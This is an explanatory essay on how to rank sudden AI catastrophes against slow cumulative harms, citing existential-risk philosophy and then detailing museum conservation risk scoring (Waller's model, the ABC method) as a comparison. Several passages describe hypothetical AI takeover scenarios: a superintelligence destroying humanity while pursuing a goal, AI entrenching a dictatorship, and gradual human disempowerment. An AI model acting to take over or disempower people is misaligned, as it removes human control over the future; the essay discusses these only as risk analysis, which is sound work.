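# Comparing sudden catastrophes and slow cumulative harms when setting priorities in AI safety

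## What are sudden and gradual AI harms, and why rank them against each other?

A *sudden catastrophe* caused by artificial intelligence (AI) is a single event that is unlikely in any given year but would destroy much or all of what people value. A *gradual harm* is a loss that builds up over years through a continuing process or many small events, none of them disastrous alone. People who work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious damage, worry about both and have limited money, staff and public attention to divide between them.

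The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives an early example of a sudden harm in *Existential Risks* (2002). A superintelligence, meaning a system far more intelligent than any human, is given a mathematical problem. To solve it, the system converts the whole solar system into computing machinery, killing the person who posed the problem. For gradual harm, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes synthetic documents and messages that become increasingly hard to tell from real ones. One forgery does little harm, but after years of them, public authorities can no longer establish what happened, and people can't be sure that a message comes from a friend.

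Suppose a foundation has ten million dollars for AI safety. It can pay engineers to study whether advanced systems stay under human control, pay for better ways of authenticating documents, or do some of each. However it splits the money, the split amounts to a ranking, even if the trustees never discuss it and the result depends on which applications happen to arrive. The same is true of how a laboratory divides its researchers' time. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, added up what one large funder, Open Philanthropy, had granted by December 2021: $196 million (about 59 per cent) for potential risks from AI, $99 million (about 30 per cent) for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and a little over $37 million (about 11 per cent) for other work on global catastrophic risks. These figures do not separate sudden from gradual AI harms, and not all of the AI money concerned threats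 to humanity's survival.

To decide where its next dollar should go, a foundation needs to know how large each risk is and how much the money would help. Bostrom noted in 2002 that a million dollars would make a vast difference to research on threats to human survival and almost none to world peace. That comparison does not show which problem is larger. The size of the risk is the natural place to start, because without it nobody can say what a reduction is worth.

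### Risk, expected loss and hazard rate

Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of the word "risk": an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its consequences. In Kasirzadeh's example of the fourth use, a language model gives incorrect medical advice in 1% of consultations and the average liability claim costs $500,000, so the risk is $5,000 per consultation. This product is the *expected loss*, and it makes it possible to compare a rare disaster with smaller harms that accumulate steadily.

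If everything an assessor wants to protect is worth 100 units, a 1% chance of suddenly losing all of it this year has an expected loss of 0.01 × 100, or 1 unit. A slow process that is certain to remove 1 unit this year has the same expected loss. The outcomes will probably look quite different at the end of the year, since the sudden risk has a 99% chance of causing no loss at all. Expected loss doesn't reflect that difference, and whether it should is a separate moral question.

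The 1% in the first world is a *hazard rate*, the chance per year that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The condition matters because some events can happen only once. At a constant hazard rate of 1%, the chance of the event happening within a century is about 63%, so a yearly risk that looks negligible adds up to a substantial one over a lifetime.

An assessor also has to decide what counts toward the 100 units. The philosopher Toby Ord defines the worst threats to humanity by what they do to its long-term potential. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes Ord's explanation that this wording leaves room for the value of the environment, other animals and whatever beings may succeed *Homo sapiens*. An assessor who counts animals, or who counts only people now alive, may rank the harms differently even with the same probabilities.

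### From bangs and whimpers to accumulative risk

Bostrom sorted risks by how many people they affect and how badly. A risk may be personal, local or global, and it may be endurable or terminal, where "terminal" means death or permanent, crippling damage. A world war with conventional weapons is global but endurable, since humanity could eventually recover. A risk that is both global and terminal is *existential*. It would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. An *existential catastrophe* is such an outcome, either human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential.

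Bostrom then divided existential risks into four kinds. In a *bang*, intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster. In a *crunch*, humans live on but never develop into posthumanity, a society of technologically enhanced beings with much greater abilities and longer lives. In a *shriek*, posthumanity arrives in a form that achieves only a tiny part of what was possible and desirable. In a *whimper*, a flourishing posthuman civilisation changes gradually but irreversibly until almost nothing people value is left.

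The whimper that worried Bostrom most works through competition. Suppose some agents spend part of their resources on play or other things they enjoy that earn them nothing, while others spend everything on growth. The second group slowly outcompetes the first, and the future fills up with activity that nobody would have called worthwhile. The process might take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it should weigh on long-term strategy now, because near-term choices could start it and it might then be impossible to stop.

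"Bangs and whimpers" does not quite mean "sudden and gradual". Speed is part of the definitions of only those two kinds, while crunches and shrieks are distinguished by the sort of future that results. A whimper also presupposes a posthuman civilisation, so the slow damage that AI might do to human institutions in the coming decades is not a whimper. If that damage permanently prevented people from reaching posthumanity, it would be a crunch in Bostrom's scheme, as would a world government that stops progress and uses surveillance to stay in power. Bostrom thought crunches much less probable than bangs.

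Sixteen years later, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2018), working from law and policy, argued in *Governing Boring Apocalypses* that the field had focused too narrowly on events. They said researchers were treating something as an existential risk only if it had a fairly distinct origin and a direct path to human extinction or ruin. They proposed instead a formula from disaster studies, in which existential risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. An earthquake is a hazard, but it becomes a risk only where buildings or institutions can fail under it (vulnerability) and stand in an earthquake zone (exposure).

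Applied to AI, the formula includes slow trends that are survivable individually. Liu and colleagues mention unemployment through automation, automated cyberattacks and computational propaganda. None of these leads directly to catastrophe, but together they might leave the public so distrustful, and governments so unable to cooperate, that humanity could not cope with a later hazard, possibly one unrelated to AI. Policies aimed only at hazards would then give a false sense of security. Liu and colleagues concede that resilience would make little difference against a sufficiently enormous hazard, such as a physics experiment that made this part of space uninhabitable. Bostrom's superintelligence might well be such a hazard, and anyone who thinks so will find the argument less persuasive. Liu and colleagues also suggest that the slower paths are potentially more likely than the spectacular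 ones, but showing that many slow paths exist does not establish that they are more likely.

Ord's definition of existential catastrophe seems to exclude slow harms. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) says that humanity loses its potential when it is locked in to a bad set of futures: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia" where civilisation survives but has little or no value. Slow processes could lead to such a dystopia. But in a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Ord describes a catastrophe as "a single decisive event", the moment at which humanity failed, rather than a combination of events that is "bad in sum".

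This definition includes catastrophes with slow causes, since decades of decline might lead up to the decisive moment, and those with slow consequences. It excludes losses with no decisive moment, where a long series of setbacks, each reversible at the time, deprives humanity of most of its future. It also excludes disasters from which humanity recovers, however many people they kill, but so does every definition of existential catastrophe.

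Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys possible definitions, including one under which humanity can lose its potential without a decisive moment. This definition compares the expected value of humanity's future at two dates, using the real chances at each date rather than anyone's beliefs. An existential catastrophe has occurred between the dates if the drop exceeds a large fraction of the expected value at the first date. Greaves thinks 90% is a natural choice for that fraction and 50% a reasonable one. If people's choices lowered the expected value by 1% of what remained each year, the total drop would pass 50% in the sixty-ninth year, though no single year's drop would come near that threshold.

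Expected value, however, already takes account of whatever is bound to happen, so a decline that was certain from the outset causes no further drop as it unfolds. On this measure, the loss occurs when the bad outcome becomes unavoidable, possibly long before anyone notices. In an example from Greaves, a dictatorship takes over the world with the help of powerful AI, which makes its rule permanent, but only the inner circle knows this, and everyone else reasonably hopes to overthrow it. Intuitively, the catastrophe is the takeover, not the discovery years later that the rule is permanent. So Ord's decisive moment may often exist even in a gradual story, though it need not be visible or look like a disaster.

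Kasirzadeh states the distinction most directly for AI, as two hypotheses. The *decisive* hypothesis concerns "abrupt large-scale events", caused by superintelligent AI, that lead to extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential. The *accumulative* hypothesis holds that less severe disruptions build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse". The hypotheses differ in how the harm comes about. In the first, a single system disrupts everything it can reach, whereas in the second, many systems each do local damage, and the damage interacts.

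Kasirzadeh illustrates gradual harm with a scenario set in 2040. Manipulation has degraded public debate, criminals can exploit household devices, surveillance is nearly universal, and automation has eliminated close to 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Already unstable markets collapse, people who no longer trust any source of information riot, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

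The accumulative hypothesis is therefore less gradual than its name suggests, because it too ends in an event. Ord could accept the whole scenario and call the blackout, or one of the wars after it, the decisive moment. Kasirzadeh places Ord on the other side by treating "decisive" and "abrupt" as almost the same, but an event can be decisive without being abrupt or violent, as when a government signs away a power that it can never get back. A future in which people lost influence year after year, with no collapse, fits neither hypothesis as Kasirzadeh words them. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe such a future in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* They hold that permanent human disempowerment need not begin with an acute disaster, because institutions can hand more and more consequential decisions to AI, shrinking meaningful human agency until there is no realistic way to restore it.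 Delegation alone does not make disempowerment permanent, since people may keep the right and the ability to take decisions back.

One objection to calling the collapse in the 2040 scenario existential is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. This is a good reason to expect a collapse to reach everywhere, but a much weaker reason to think that the survivors could never rebuild, which is what would make it existential.

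Kasirzadeh claims that there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative route less plausible, not that it is more likely, and recommends that safety research give "equal attention" to how social harms compound. The argument doesn't fully support that recommendation, because not knowing which of two risks is larger is a reason to find out, and perhaps to hedge in the meantime, but doesn't show that they deserve equal attention. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that accumulative risks are harder to model mathematically and that nobody yet has good methods for calculating how they combine.

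### Three contrasts that often run together

AI harms differ in speed, in severity (existential or limited) and in when they occur (now or in the future). Public debate tends to merge these distinctions, grouping sudden harms with existential and future ones, and gradual harms with limited and present ones. Kasirzadeh cites an interview with Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google to speak openly about existential risk. Hinton distinguished his concerns from the ethical ones raised by the researcher Timnit Gebru, which he did not regard as "existentially serious". People can easily extend this judgement about severity to speed or date, although it doesn't imply anything about either.

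All four combinations of speed and severity are possible:

| | Limited | Existential |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden** | An AI-driven cyberattack blacks out several countries, and engineers restore the power | A superintelligence destroys humanity while pursuing some other goal |
| **Gradual** | Automation pushes people out of their jobs over a decade, and they later find other work | People hand decisions to AI until they have permanently lost influence over their future |

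Both sudden and gradual harms can occur now or in the future. A small error in automated trading can already set off a rapid chain reaction in financial markets. Bostrom's competitive whimper is gradual, but would happen only after the rise of a civilisation that does not exist yet. AI is not the only possible source of gradual existential harm. Greaves lists the possibility that extreme climate change permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support, without making extinction happen any sooner.

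Mixing up the contrasts makes the comparison misleading. Comparing extinction with job losses shows that extinction is worse, but not that sudden harms matter more than gradual ones. People make the opposite mistake when they treat a harm as more urgent merely because it has already begun. Sienicki and Sienicki caution that even a civilisation-scale disaster is not existential if people survive it and keep, or can regain, both a working civilisation and real control over their future. This caution applies to both rows of the table.

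Harms that move from one category to another over time are hard to classify. The forged messages in this section's opening story are a limited harm today. Whether they belong under "existential" depends on where the process ends, which an assessor has to estimate, much as they would estimate the chance of a sudden takeover.

### Why conservation is a useful comparison

Museum conservators have long had to compare sudden and gradual harms. A fire can destroy a collection in one night, but most museums go many years without one. Light fades a watercolour a little every day it hangs on the wall. The same budget has to pay for sprinklers and blinds. The Canadian Conservation Institute and ICCROM, an intergovernmental organisation for the care of cultural heritage, developed a method that puts both threats on a single scale, the expected loss of a collection's value per year. Nobody appears to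 have published work applying this method to AI risk, so using it there is an experiment, and museums' experience is the best available guide to how it might go.

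## How do conservators compare a rare fire with slow fading?

In the early 1990s, about thirty people looked after some eight million specimens and objects at the Canadian Museum of Nature in Ottawa. Waller's *Conservation Risk Assessment* (1994) describes how they tried to estimate every threat to those collections on one scale. Other conservators were already writing about risk, but they mostly meant disasters. Waller wanted to estimate the total risk to a collection, which includes damage nobody would call a disaster.

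The staff first worked in small groups to list every danger they could think of. They then sorted the dangers under ten *agents of deterioration*: physical forces, criminals, fire, water, pests, contaminants, light, incorrect temperature, incorrect humidity and custodial neglect, which covers specimens that someone has misplaced, failed to document or never legally acquired. Every danger fitted under one of the ten, which helped convince the staff that the scheme was comprehensive. The fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because any danger that nobody thought of would be missing from the lists too. Waller (2013), in *Cultural Property Risk Analysis Model (CPRAM)*, concedes that no assessment can identify every risk.

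The same agent can act at different speeds, so Waller also sorted risks into three types. Type 1 risks are rare and catastrophic, type 2 risks are sporadic and moderately severe, and type 3 risks are constant and gradual. Physical forces, for example, include earthquakes (type 1), dropped drawers of specimens (type 2) and the slow sagging of badly supported specimens (type 3). Each type calls for different evidence. Conservators use statistics and outside experts to estimate the risk from earthquakes, the museum's own condition reports for dropped drawers, and conservation research for sagging.

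The magnitude of a risk is then a product of three numbers, all for a period of 100 years:

magnitude = probability (or extent) × fraction susceptible × loss in value

The first number for an earthquake is the chance that it happens within the century. For a gradual process that chance is practically one and therefore uninformative, so Waller replaced it with *extent*, which is how far the process goes. For example, people will handle almost every pressed plant in a herbarium over a century, but the amount of damage they do varies. The *fraction susceptible* is the part of the collection that the agent can harm, such as the minerals that turn powdery in the wrong humidity. *Loss in value* is the drop in the collection's usefulness for its purpose, which at this museum was mainly research.

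Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening within the century and would damage 20% of a collection, reducing the value of that part by 10%. Its magnitude is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.01. A slow process that is certain to reduce the value of 10% of the collection by 10% over the century also has a magnitude of 0.01. In both cases the museum should expect to lose 1% of the collection's value in a century.

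Stronger earthquakes happen less often, and a collection manager can't easily consider the whole range of strengths. Waller therefore asked managers to picture a single earthquake that had roughly an even chance of happening within 100 years and would shift loose objects by about ten centimetres. Managers could answer that question, but it left out the stronger, rarer earthquake, which might do damage far out of proportion to its strength. One remedy is to split a hazard into several risks. In 1994 Waller counted every fire as type 1. The 2013 version has three kinds of fire: one that consumes the building, one that stops at a single fire compartment, and one that destroys only the object where it starts.

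The line between an event and a process is less firm than the three types suggest. In *A risk model for collection preservation*, Waller (2002) defines an event as a process that finishes within a fixed period, and accepts that the distinction depends on the time scale and is sometimes arbitrary. It also depends on the observer. A fire is rare for one museum but routine for a national agency that advises thousands of museums. No observer has that wider view of human extinction, because there is only one humanity.

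Waller also argues that a museum should judge its care of a collection by the risks it forecasts and reduces, and only secondarily by the damage that occurs. During the Second World War, a German museum moved its most valuable collections to the basement of a large brewery. A bomb fell down an air shaft and destroyed them, while the less valuable collections in the museum building survived. Waller attributes the loss to bad luck and doesn't think it makes the decision a bad one. By the same reasoning, a museum can't conclude that it is well protected just because it has never had a fire.

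### The ABC scales

The Canadian Conservation Institute's *The ABC Method* (2016), a manual by Stefan Michalski and José Luiz Pedersoli, keeps the multiplication of a few factors but gives the result as a fraction of the asset's value per year. The *asset* is everything whose value the institution is protecting, which may include buildings and grounds as well as a collection.

Assessors score each risk on three scales. A stands for frequency or rate, B for the loss of value in each affected item, and C for the share of the asset that the risk affects. The sum of the scores is the *magnitude of risk* (MR):

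- A = 5 − log₁₀(years between events, or years for a process to do the stated damage)
- B = 5 + log₁₀(fraction of value lost in each affected item)
- C = 5 + log₁₀(fraction of the asset's value affected)
- MR = A + B + C
- expected yearly loss, as a fraction of the asset's value = 10^(MR − 15)

The base-10 logarithm of a number is the power of ten that gives the number, so log₁₀(100) is 2 and log₁₀(0.1) is −1. Adding the logarithms of numbers is equivalent to multiplying the numbers, so the assessor can add three small scores where Waller multiplied fractions. The 15 in the last formula cancels the three fives. One point on any scale is a factor of ten, and half a point is a factor of about three.

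| Score | A: years between events, or years to reach the damage | B: value lost in each affected item | C: share of the asset's value affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.01% |

An MR of 15 therefore means losing the whole asset within a year, as might happen in a war zone. An MR of 13 means an expected loss of 1% a year, and an MR of 10 means 1% in a thousand years.

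For an event, A comes from the average time between occurrences. If staff remember three accidents of the same kind in 25 years, the average gap is about eight years, and A is 4 to the nearest half point. Scientists often state earthquake risks as probabilities, such as a 10% chance in 50 years. Dividing 50 by 0.1 gives one earthquake in 500 years, or an A of about 2½. The division is approximate, but the error is trivial on a scale where each point represents a factor of ten.

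Fires are too rare for most museums to estimate their frequency from their own records. The Canadian Conservation Institute instead uses figures based on ten years of fires in Canadian museums and the advice of fire experts. A museum with the lowest level of fire protection can expect a fire about every 140 years, and about 26% of those fires spread to the whole building, so it would burn down completely about once every 540 years.

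Where no such record exists, the assessor can break the event into steps and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a severe downpour comes once in 50 years. A sound roof leaks somewhere in one out of ten such storms, display cases cover half the floor beneath it, and one case in fifty lets water in. Multiplying 1/50 by 1/10, 1/2 and 1/50 shows that objects would get wet once in 50,000 years. If the roof were certain to leak and the cases always let water in, objects would get wet once in 100 years. The multiplication is valid only if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, and an error in any estimate carries into the result.

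### How a slow process gets a score

Fading is gradual, so an assessor can't count how often it happens, but there are two ways to give it an A score. One is to choose a degree of damage and estimate how long fading takes to reach it. According to the Canadian Conservation Institute, the most light-sensitive colours fade completely after a dose of about 30 million lux-hours (lux measures how brightly light falls on a surface). If a gallery is lit at 1,000 lux for 3,000 hours a year, its textiles receive 3 million lux-hours a year, and their most sensitive colours will be gone in ten years. A is then 4, and B is the value a textile loses when those colours are gone.

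The other way is to choose a period first and estimate how much damage builds up in it. For a period of 30 years, A is about 3½, and B is the loss of value the assessor expects by the end of that period.

If a process removes a constant fraction *r* of an item's original value each year, the choice makes no difference. After *t* years the item has lost *rt* of its value, so:

A + B = 5 − log₁₀(*t*) + 5 + log₁₀(*rt*) = 10 + log₁₀(*r*)

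The period *t* cancels out of the total. Suppose a textile loses 10% of its value in 30 years. A is 3.52 and B is 4, for a total of 7.52. After 90 years at the same rate, it has lost 30%, so A is 3.05 and B is 4.48, and the total is again 7.52 if the scores are added before rounding. The assessor must still use the same period for both scores. Combining the damage expected after a century with the A score for ten years would overstate the risk tenfold.

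The equality depends on a steady rate of damage and on value falling in proportion to the damage, neither of which is guaranteed. Once a dye has disappeared, it cannot fade further, so counting more years lowers the score, and the choice of time horizon can change the ranking. Value may also fall suddenly. The ink on a specimen label can fade for decades without causing researchers any trouble, then become illegible within a few years, leaving the label nearly worthless. An assessor might score that process as trivial over thirty years but as a total loss over sixty.

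Small repeated accidents also count as processes. If a historic house moves its textiles into storage every winter, a single move may cause only a snag or two, too little to score. Over 30 years, the snags add up to damage that a curator can describe and judge. The Canadian Conservation Institute recommends treating anything that happens more than once a year as a process. Kasirzadeh's forged messages, each nearly harmless, would count as a process under this rule.

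### One fire and one faded gallery

Suppose a museum has a fire about once in 100 years that destroys a tenth of its collection's value. Light is also fading another tenth of the collection, and that part will lose 10% of its value in 30 years.

| | Fire | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 − log₁₀(100) = 3 | 5 − log₁₀(30) ≈ 3.5 |
| B | 5 + log₁₀(1) = 5 | 5 + log₁₀(0.1) = 4 |
| C | 5 + log₁₀(0.1) = 4 | 5 + log₁₀(0.1) = 4 |
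| MR | 12 | about 11.5 |
| Expected loss per year | 0.1% of the asset | 0.033% of the asset |

Ordinary arithmetic gives the same answer. The fire takes 10% of the asset once a century, or 0.1% a year on average. The fading takes 10% of 10%, or 1%, of the asset over 30 years, which is about 0.033% a year. The fire is therefore three times as large a risk. To combine the two, the assessor has to go back to the yearly losses, which add up to 0.133%, an MR of about 12.1.

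Waller's older formula also ranks the fire above the fading, but by a smaller margin. A hazard rate of 1% again means about a 63% chance of fire within a century, so the fire's magnitude is 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.063. The fading would come to 0.033 if it continued at the same rate. The gap is smaller because the older formula counts at most one fire per century, while the ABC method counts the average number of fires. This difference hardly matters for sorting large risks from small ones.

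The two yearly figures are expected losses, so they don't show that many years pass without a fire. The factor of three between them is also small. The two risks would be equal if the curators decided that the faded objects would lose 30% of their value instead of 10%. Rounding alone can make the order uncertain. On the half-point scale, an A of 3½ stands for anything from 20 to 60 years, and a B or C of 4 for anything from 6% to 20%. The fading scores would fit a yearly loss anywhere between 0.006% and 0.2%, and the fire scores, assuming total destruction of whatever burns, anywhere between 0.03% and 0.33%. A half-point difference is therefore a weak reason to put one risk ahead of another, while a difference of two or three points is a much better one.

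### Sharing out the value

To assign a C score, the assessor must know what share of the asset's value a risk affects, which can't be found by counting objects. In 1994 Waller mostly used the fraction of specimens, but noted that the estimate would ideally reflect their share of the collection's value. The ABC method does this with a *value pie*, a chart of how the asset's total value is divided among its parts. The people responsible for the asset agree on this division.

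In the manual's example, an institution assigns 50% of its total value to the building, 40% to the collections and 10% to the site. It divides the collections into four groups, each worth 10% of the total: 6 textile treasures, 1,200 average textiles, 4 non-textile treasures and 10,000 average non-textile objects. One textile treasure is therefore worth about 1.7% of the total, and one average textile about 0.008%.

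Suppose a risk affects 2 of the textile treasures and 30 of the average textiles. The treasures make up about 3.3% of the asset's value and the average textiles only 0.25%, so C is about 3½, and leaving out the average textiles would hardly change it. If the institution had valued all its 11,239 items equally, the same 32 textiles would have made up less than 0.3% of the asset's value, and the estimated risk would have been less than a twelfth as large.

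Such a chart can imply relative values that look odd. The same institution gives its building's twelve windows 20% of the asset's value, so one window is worth as much as 200 average textiles. The Canadian Conservation Institute advises people who think such a ratio is wrong to adjust the shares until the chart fits both their mandate and their judgement. The Institute defends this ratio because the windows are essential to the building and the building matters more than the collection.

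For complicated assets, the manual has a scoring procedure. A team agrees on which kinds of value matter and gives each a weight, for instance 15 for historical value, 5 for scientific value and 1 for artistic value. It then scores each group of objects on each kind of value, multiplies the scores by the weights and adds them up. If the members can't agree, they may vote, but they have to record the arguments on both sides. The resulting shares of value still aren't objective, but they are visible, so someone who dislikes the final ranking can change a share and see how the ranking responds.

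The parts of a pie can be kinds of value instead of physical objects. For example, an assessor can divide a historic building's value into evidential, historical, aesthetic and communal value, and score what a risk does to each. Without that option, the method would be hard to extend to things like public trust or political freedom. The manual also allows for *ensemble value*, the extra worth of a complete set. Breaking one plate of a famous dinner service destroys that extra worth, so it isn't part of the loss when a second plate breaks.

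The pie matters less for the very largest risks. A fire that consumes everything has a C of 5 however the institution divides the value. Pedersoli, Antomarchi and Michalski (2016), in *A Guide to Risk Management of Cultural Heritage*, show this with an imagined historic house whose building holds 50% of the value, its museum collection 30% and its archive 20%. They compare three risks:

- **A large fire.** National statistics suggest one about every 300 years for a museum with basic precautions. It would destroy practically everything, so the score is 2½ + 5 + 5 = 12½.
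- **Theft from open display.** Thieves have struck three times in 75 years, taking one small object each time. The 300 originals on display hold 21% of the asset's value, so one of them is worth 0.07%. The score is 3½ + 5 + 2 = 10½.
- **Cheap cardboard boxes.** In 30 years they will brown the two sheets that touch the cardboard, out of about 200 in each box. The boxed papers hold 15% of the asset's value, so the browned sheets hold 0.15%, and each loses very little of its worth. The score is 3½ + 2 + 2 = 7½.

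The risk from fire is about a hundred times as large as the risk from theft, although a theft is twelve times as likely in any given year. The fire risk is also about 100,000 times as large as the risk from the boxes, and no plausible disagreement about the value pie would make up that difference. These scores rank the problems, but they don't show which remedy would save the most value for its cost.

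### How many damaged prints are as bad as one lost print?

When a thief takes an object or a fire consumes it, B is 5. Partial damage is harder to score, because few people have a sense of what it means for a print to lose 1% of its value, let alone 0.01%. Assessors can choose a percentage directly, pick from a scale of words that runs from "trace" to "total", or look at a grey square with a white piece cut out of it. The Canadian Conservation Institute considers only the *equivalence judgement* rigorous. In this method, assessors decide how many items could suffer the damage before the institution would rather lose one item completely.

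The manual's example is slight browning of paper. Archivists whose job is to preserve information might accept slight browning of 10,000 sheets to avoid losing one entirely. Each browned sheet has lost 1/10,000 of its value, so B is 1. The curator of a collection of fine art prints might accept the browning of only about 100 prints to save one, so each has lost 1/100 of its value, and B is 3. If A and C are the same, browning is a hundred times as serious a risk for the print collection. Neither institution is mistaken, because a browned letter is as readable as before, while people come to a print collection to look at the prints.

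It is hard to imagine 10,000 damaged objects, and the exercise is meaningless for a gallery that owns 500 paintings. The manual's solution is an *equivalence chain*. The judges compare one item with ten similar items and ask how much damage to each of the ten would be as bad as losing the one. By definition, that damage is a 10% loss. They then imagine that the single item has suffered only this 10% loss, and ask what lighter damage to each of the ten would be equally bad. That is a 1% loss. Two more rounds bring them to 0.01% without their having to picture more than eleven objects at a time.

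Errors multiply along the chain. If the judges are too lenient by a factor of two at each of the four steps, the final figure is off by a factor of sixteen, more than a full point on the B scale. The method also assumes that damage adds up across items, so that a little harm to each of many is as bad as great harm to one. Conservators may accept this more readily for sheets of paper than for things that matter as a group. The comparison also requires a supply of similar items, which is a problem when an institution has only one of something, and much of what people fear losing to AI also exists only once.

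### Separating the damage from its cost

Scoring B takes two steps. Conservators first make a technical estimate of how much the light will fade the dye in 30 years. They then make a value judgement about how much worse off the museum would be with the faded textile. The Canadian Conservation Institute wants every report to show the two answers separately. It draws on studies of risk assessment in other public fields, where people outside the profession demanded the best technical estimates from experts but wanted to decide for themselves how much the damage mattered.

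Separating the steps also helps people find out what they disagree about. Two curators who score fading differently may disagree about the dye or about how much the colour matters, and a laboratory test could settle only the first disagreement. The second step is sometimes unnecessary. For example, a museum that only wants to know which gallery has the worst lighting can use the first noticeable fading as its standard everywhere and rank the galleries by A and C alone. The steps are seldom completely separate, since a curator often knows the most about both the material and its importance.

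For the value judgement, the manual recommends asking each person separately and letting the group discuss the answers only afterwards. Many groups have been given the same risk to score, and their anonymous B scores often differed by as much as 3 points, a factor of a thousand. After discussion, most people were within 1 point of each other, which is still a factor of ten. The discussion may have cleared up misunderstandings about the damage, or some people may have given way, so agreement helps an institution decide but doesn't prove that the score is right.

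Conservators also record how uncertain their estimates are. Waller's first assessment had a single estimate for each risk, with upper and lower ones planned for the next round. In the ABC method, assessors make a likely, a high and a low estimate of A, B and C, where the high and low ones should be extreme but plausible. The manual suggests imagining twenty believable versions of the same story and taking the best and the worst. For the thefts from the historic house, Pedersoli and colleagues use one stolen object per theft as both the likely and the low estimate, and three as the high one. The high estimate raises C from 2 to 2½, so the MR lies between 10½ and 11.

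Adding up the three high scores gives a more pessimistic result than any one of them separately, because it assumes that the frequency, the damage and the share affected all turn out badly together. If the errors are unrelated, that is much less likely than only one turning out badly. The total is still useful as a warning. The Canadian Conservation Institute advises institutions to act as soon as possible on large, well-understood risks, and to study large, uncertain ones further with the same urgency.

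Because the MR scale is logarithmic, an assessor who averages possible scores will understate the risk. Suppose an assessor thinks a risk is equally likely to have an MR of 10 or 12. The average score is 11, which corresponds to an expected loss of 0.01% a year. But the two possible losses are 0.001% and 0.1% a year, and their average is about 0.05%, five times as much, so the correct MR is 11.7. The error grows as the uncertainty widens, because the high estimate accounts for more of the expected loss.

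## What happened when institutions ranked all their risks together?

The Canadian Museum of Nature completed its first full risk assessment in 1993. It took about three person-years, and Waller expected it to need a fourth before all the estimates were final. Four person-years was roughly a tenth of the museum's annual staff budget for collection care. Staff made 19 assessments of 15 collections, because parts of some collections differed too much in content or storage to share one. They considered 23 categories of risk for each collection, and in most cases fewer than half threatened more than 0.01% of the collection's value over a century.

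The fish collection held about a million specimens in 100,000 jars of preserving fluid. Its largest risk was the slow loss of alcohol from the many small jars that sealed badly. Alcohol evaporates faster than water, so the remaining fluid was gradually becoming too weak to preserve the fish properly. The second largest risk was an earthquake that would knock jars off the shelves.

Fire was the largest risk to the plant collection, some 600,000 pressed specimens that the museum kept in a rented five-storey building with other tenants and no sprinklers. Handling damage came second and unreturned loans third, both well ahead of insects. That order surprised the assessors, but researchers used the collection heavily and the museum already controlled pests effectively. The same museum, using the same method, had thus ranked a gradual harm first for its fish and a sudden one first for its plants,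 because of details specific to each collection, such as the jar lids and the rented building.

No risk to the mineral collection clearly ranked first. The ten largest ranged from 0.28% to 2.5% of the collection's value per century, a ninefold spread, and Waller thought the estimates were accurate to a factor of ten at best, so he treated all ten as equal. Identifying one of them was still useful, because the museum could reduce it simply by telling staff about it. Staff who cleaned specimens were moving them between solutions of different temperatures, which can crack a mineral, and the most vulnerable specimens were largely the ones with the highest display value.

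These figures were interim, and Waller said they ranged from highly accurate to little better than guesses. Nobody knew enough even to guess at two of the risks to the fish, including the effect of storing them too warm. A risk without a number is left out of a ranking, though it may be large.

### The same museum five and ten years later

The museum repeated the exercise in 1998 and 2003. Between the first two rounds, it moved its collections from rented warehouses into a new building designed for them, bought better storage furniture and trained staff for emergencies. Waller (2008), in *Comprehensive Risk Assessment*, reports that all but two categories of risk fell. The risk from rare catastrophes fell the most, because a modern building on a well-chosen site protects against many of them.

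The two exceptions rose slightly. Roof leaks became a larger risk because every collection now sat directly under a flat roof, whereas some had previously been in multistorey buildings. The project greatly reduced the sudden risks, but it increased the slow risk from incorrect preserving fluid because staff who were busy planning the building and the move had less time for routine maintenance.

The gradual risks added up to about 100 times the total for rare catastrophes, and so did the sporadic risks, such as handling accidents. The museum therefore focused on those two groups. Waller acknowledges that rare risks are the hardest to identify, so their total was probably too low. But to close the gap, the rare risks that staff missed would have to add up to about 100 times the ones they found.

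Charts in Waller (2015), in *Managing Risks to Cultural Property*, show how the museum's 22 categories ranked in both later rounds. Fire came eleventh in 1998 and tenth in 2003. The category that includes incorrect preserving fluid came first both times, so the problem evidently remained ten years after weak alcohol had topped the list for fish.

The same slides show how much the rankings depend on the way an institution assigns value. If every object in the museum is worth the same, one of its 19 collection units ranks ninth for losses. If each section of the museum is worth the same instead, that unit ranks first and another drops from third to eleventh, with no change to the physical estimates.

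### Five institutions, with fire near the top

Sudden events did much worse in a later group of assessments. Between 2010 and 2017 the Canadian Conservation Institute applied the ABC method to two historic houses, an archive, an art gallery and a science and technology museum. Karsten (2019), in *Identifying Collections Vulnerable to Disasters*, compared the results. On the method's logarithmic scale, where one point is a factor of ten, the emergencies scored as follows:

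| Institution | Fire | Expected yearly loss from fire | Largest other emergency risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historic house 1 | 12.2 | 0.17% | Roof collapse, 11.5 |
| Historic house 2 | 12.2 | 0.16% | Severe weather, 9.7 |
| Archive | 12.1 | 0.12% | Severe weather, 8.1 |
| Art gallery | 10.7 | 0.005% | Water, 9.5 |
| Science and technology museum | 9.6 | 0.0004% | Earthquake, 10.1 |

Fire was the largest risk at both houses. They had only basic fire protection, and much of the value at stake was in the buildings themselves. The fire risk at the first house was more than 400 times that at the science museum, which had good protection almost everywhere.

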